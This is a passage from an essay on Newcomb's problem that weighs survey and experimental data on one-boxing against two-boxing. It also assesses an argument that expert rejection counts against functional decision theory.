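| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| US residents, first new experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| US residents, second new experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |
| Academic philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
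| Decision theorists among them | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The philosophers' figures don't add up to 100% because many gave other answers, such as that they were undecided. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it.

The two new experiments gave opposite results, although their stories were almost identical. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether they will accept. If it predicted they would refuse, $1,000,000 is already in their bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing.

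In the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information it collected before the show. They also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to consider what they would get if the machine was wrong. Finally, they recruited people through a different website.

The researchers suspect that the extra questions had the largest effect. They think people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal, and that thinking about the machine's possible mistakes weakens this habit. But they changed three things at once, so the experiments can't show which one mattered. They also excluded about 71% of participants in each experiment, mostly for failing checks or comprehension questions, and the rest may not be typical.

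The experiments also tested a distinction that causal decision theorists use to explain why two-boxing can feel uncomfortable. A two-boxer can think taking both boxes is right and still hope to learn that she took only one, since that would mean she is probably rich. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and to say what they would prefer to learn. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. Most of them don't seem to have chosen the way causal decision theorists describe, though some may have wanted to give consistent answers.

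We can't safely conclude from these figures that one-boxing is the natural human response, or that a correct theory should therefore recommend it. Even a stable majority for one-boxing would not favour FDT over EDT, which also recommends one-boxing when box B is opaque. It might not even count against CDT. The paper describes the philosopher Dilip Ninan's argument that people may one-box because they think there is a small chance that their choice affects the contents. With the usual sums, a follower of CDT should one-box if that chance is above 0.1%, since a 0.1% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 is worth the $1,000 given up. The lopsided stakes therefore make the original problem a poor test of which theory people follow.

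Transparent boxes would be a better test in this respect, because someone who can see $1,000,000 in box B has little reason to suspect that taking both boxes will make it disappear. Making the boxes transparent would also distinguish FDT from EDT.

The split among philosophers is clearer but hard to interpret. Decision theorists two-box far more often than other philosophers, and a gap that large is unlikely to be a sampling accident. Comparisons between smaller groups are much less reliable. At departments similar to those in the survey's 2009 edition, the blog post found more one-boxers than two-boxers among specialists in aesthetics, but only 14 of them gave a view on the problem, and the percentages correspond to four one-boxers and three two-boxers. The post's author, a one-boxer who thinks decision theorists are badly wrong, warns that one email discussion could have changed the result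 for a small field.

The post also uses the survey to examine a popular explanation of the dispute, that supporters of FDT identify with their algorithm while academic decision theorists identify with their body. Of 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity, 67% favoured a psychological view, compared with 44% of philosophers at the same departments. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the sample is small and people can think of themselves as minds without thinking of themselves as algorithms.

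### The argument from expert rejection

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argued against FDT partly on the grounds that we should distrust a view that practically every relevant expert rejects after considering it at length. He also asked why introductory students so often like something similar to FDT when specialists don't. He borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's rule of thumb that mainstream experts are usually right when they call a view incorrect and publish their reasons, and usually wrong when they merely refuse to engage.

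Bentham's Bulldog's claim that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT is based on his own informal count. The PhilPapers survey can't confirm it, since it asked respondents how many boxes they would take, not which decision theory they accept. The 21% of decision theorists who one-box may follow EDT or something else. Academic philosophers have also defended several related views, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Greene's approach, when applied to dispositions, recommends one-boxing even with transparent boxes. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that many people find such ideas intuitive, but says philosophers have mostly rejected them because the details don't work.

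The experts also may not have examined FDT itself thoroughly. In 2019, MacAskill wrote that academic decision theorists had discussed it little in public. He called his own critique a quick note and said he was not much of a decision theorist.

Besides Armstrong's request to be counted, one reply disputed the definition of an expert. It claimed that many accomplished philosophers now work outside universities, for example at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. It gave no figures, so its claim is no better supported than the one it answers.

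The students' training might have corrected a mistake, or it might have taught them their teachers' assumptions. People who already find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to specialise in decision theory. The PhilPapers survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't follow the same people through their training.

Expert opinion is stronger evidence for some objections to FDT than for others. Specialists are good at judging whether a theory's definitions are adequate, so their doubts about FDT's counterfactuals deserve considerable weight, especially since FDT's authors acknowledge that the account of these counterfactuals is incomplete. In Bomb, specialists have no such advantage over informed defenders of FDT, because both sides can agree on the probabilities, the payoffs and what FDT recommends. They disagree about whether to judge the agent's act or her policy,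 and the number of experts who favor judging the act is weak evidence unless their reasons would also persuade someone who judges the policy.
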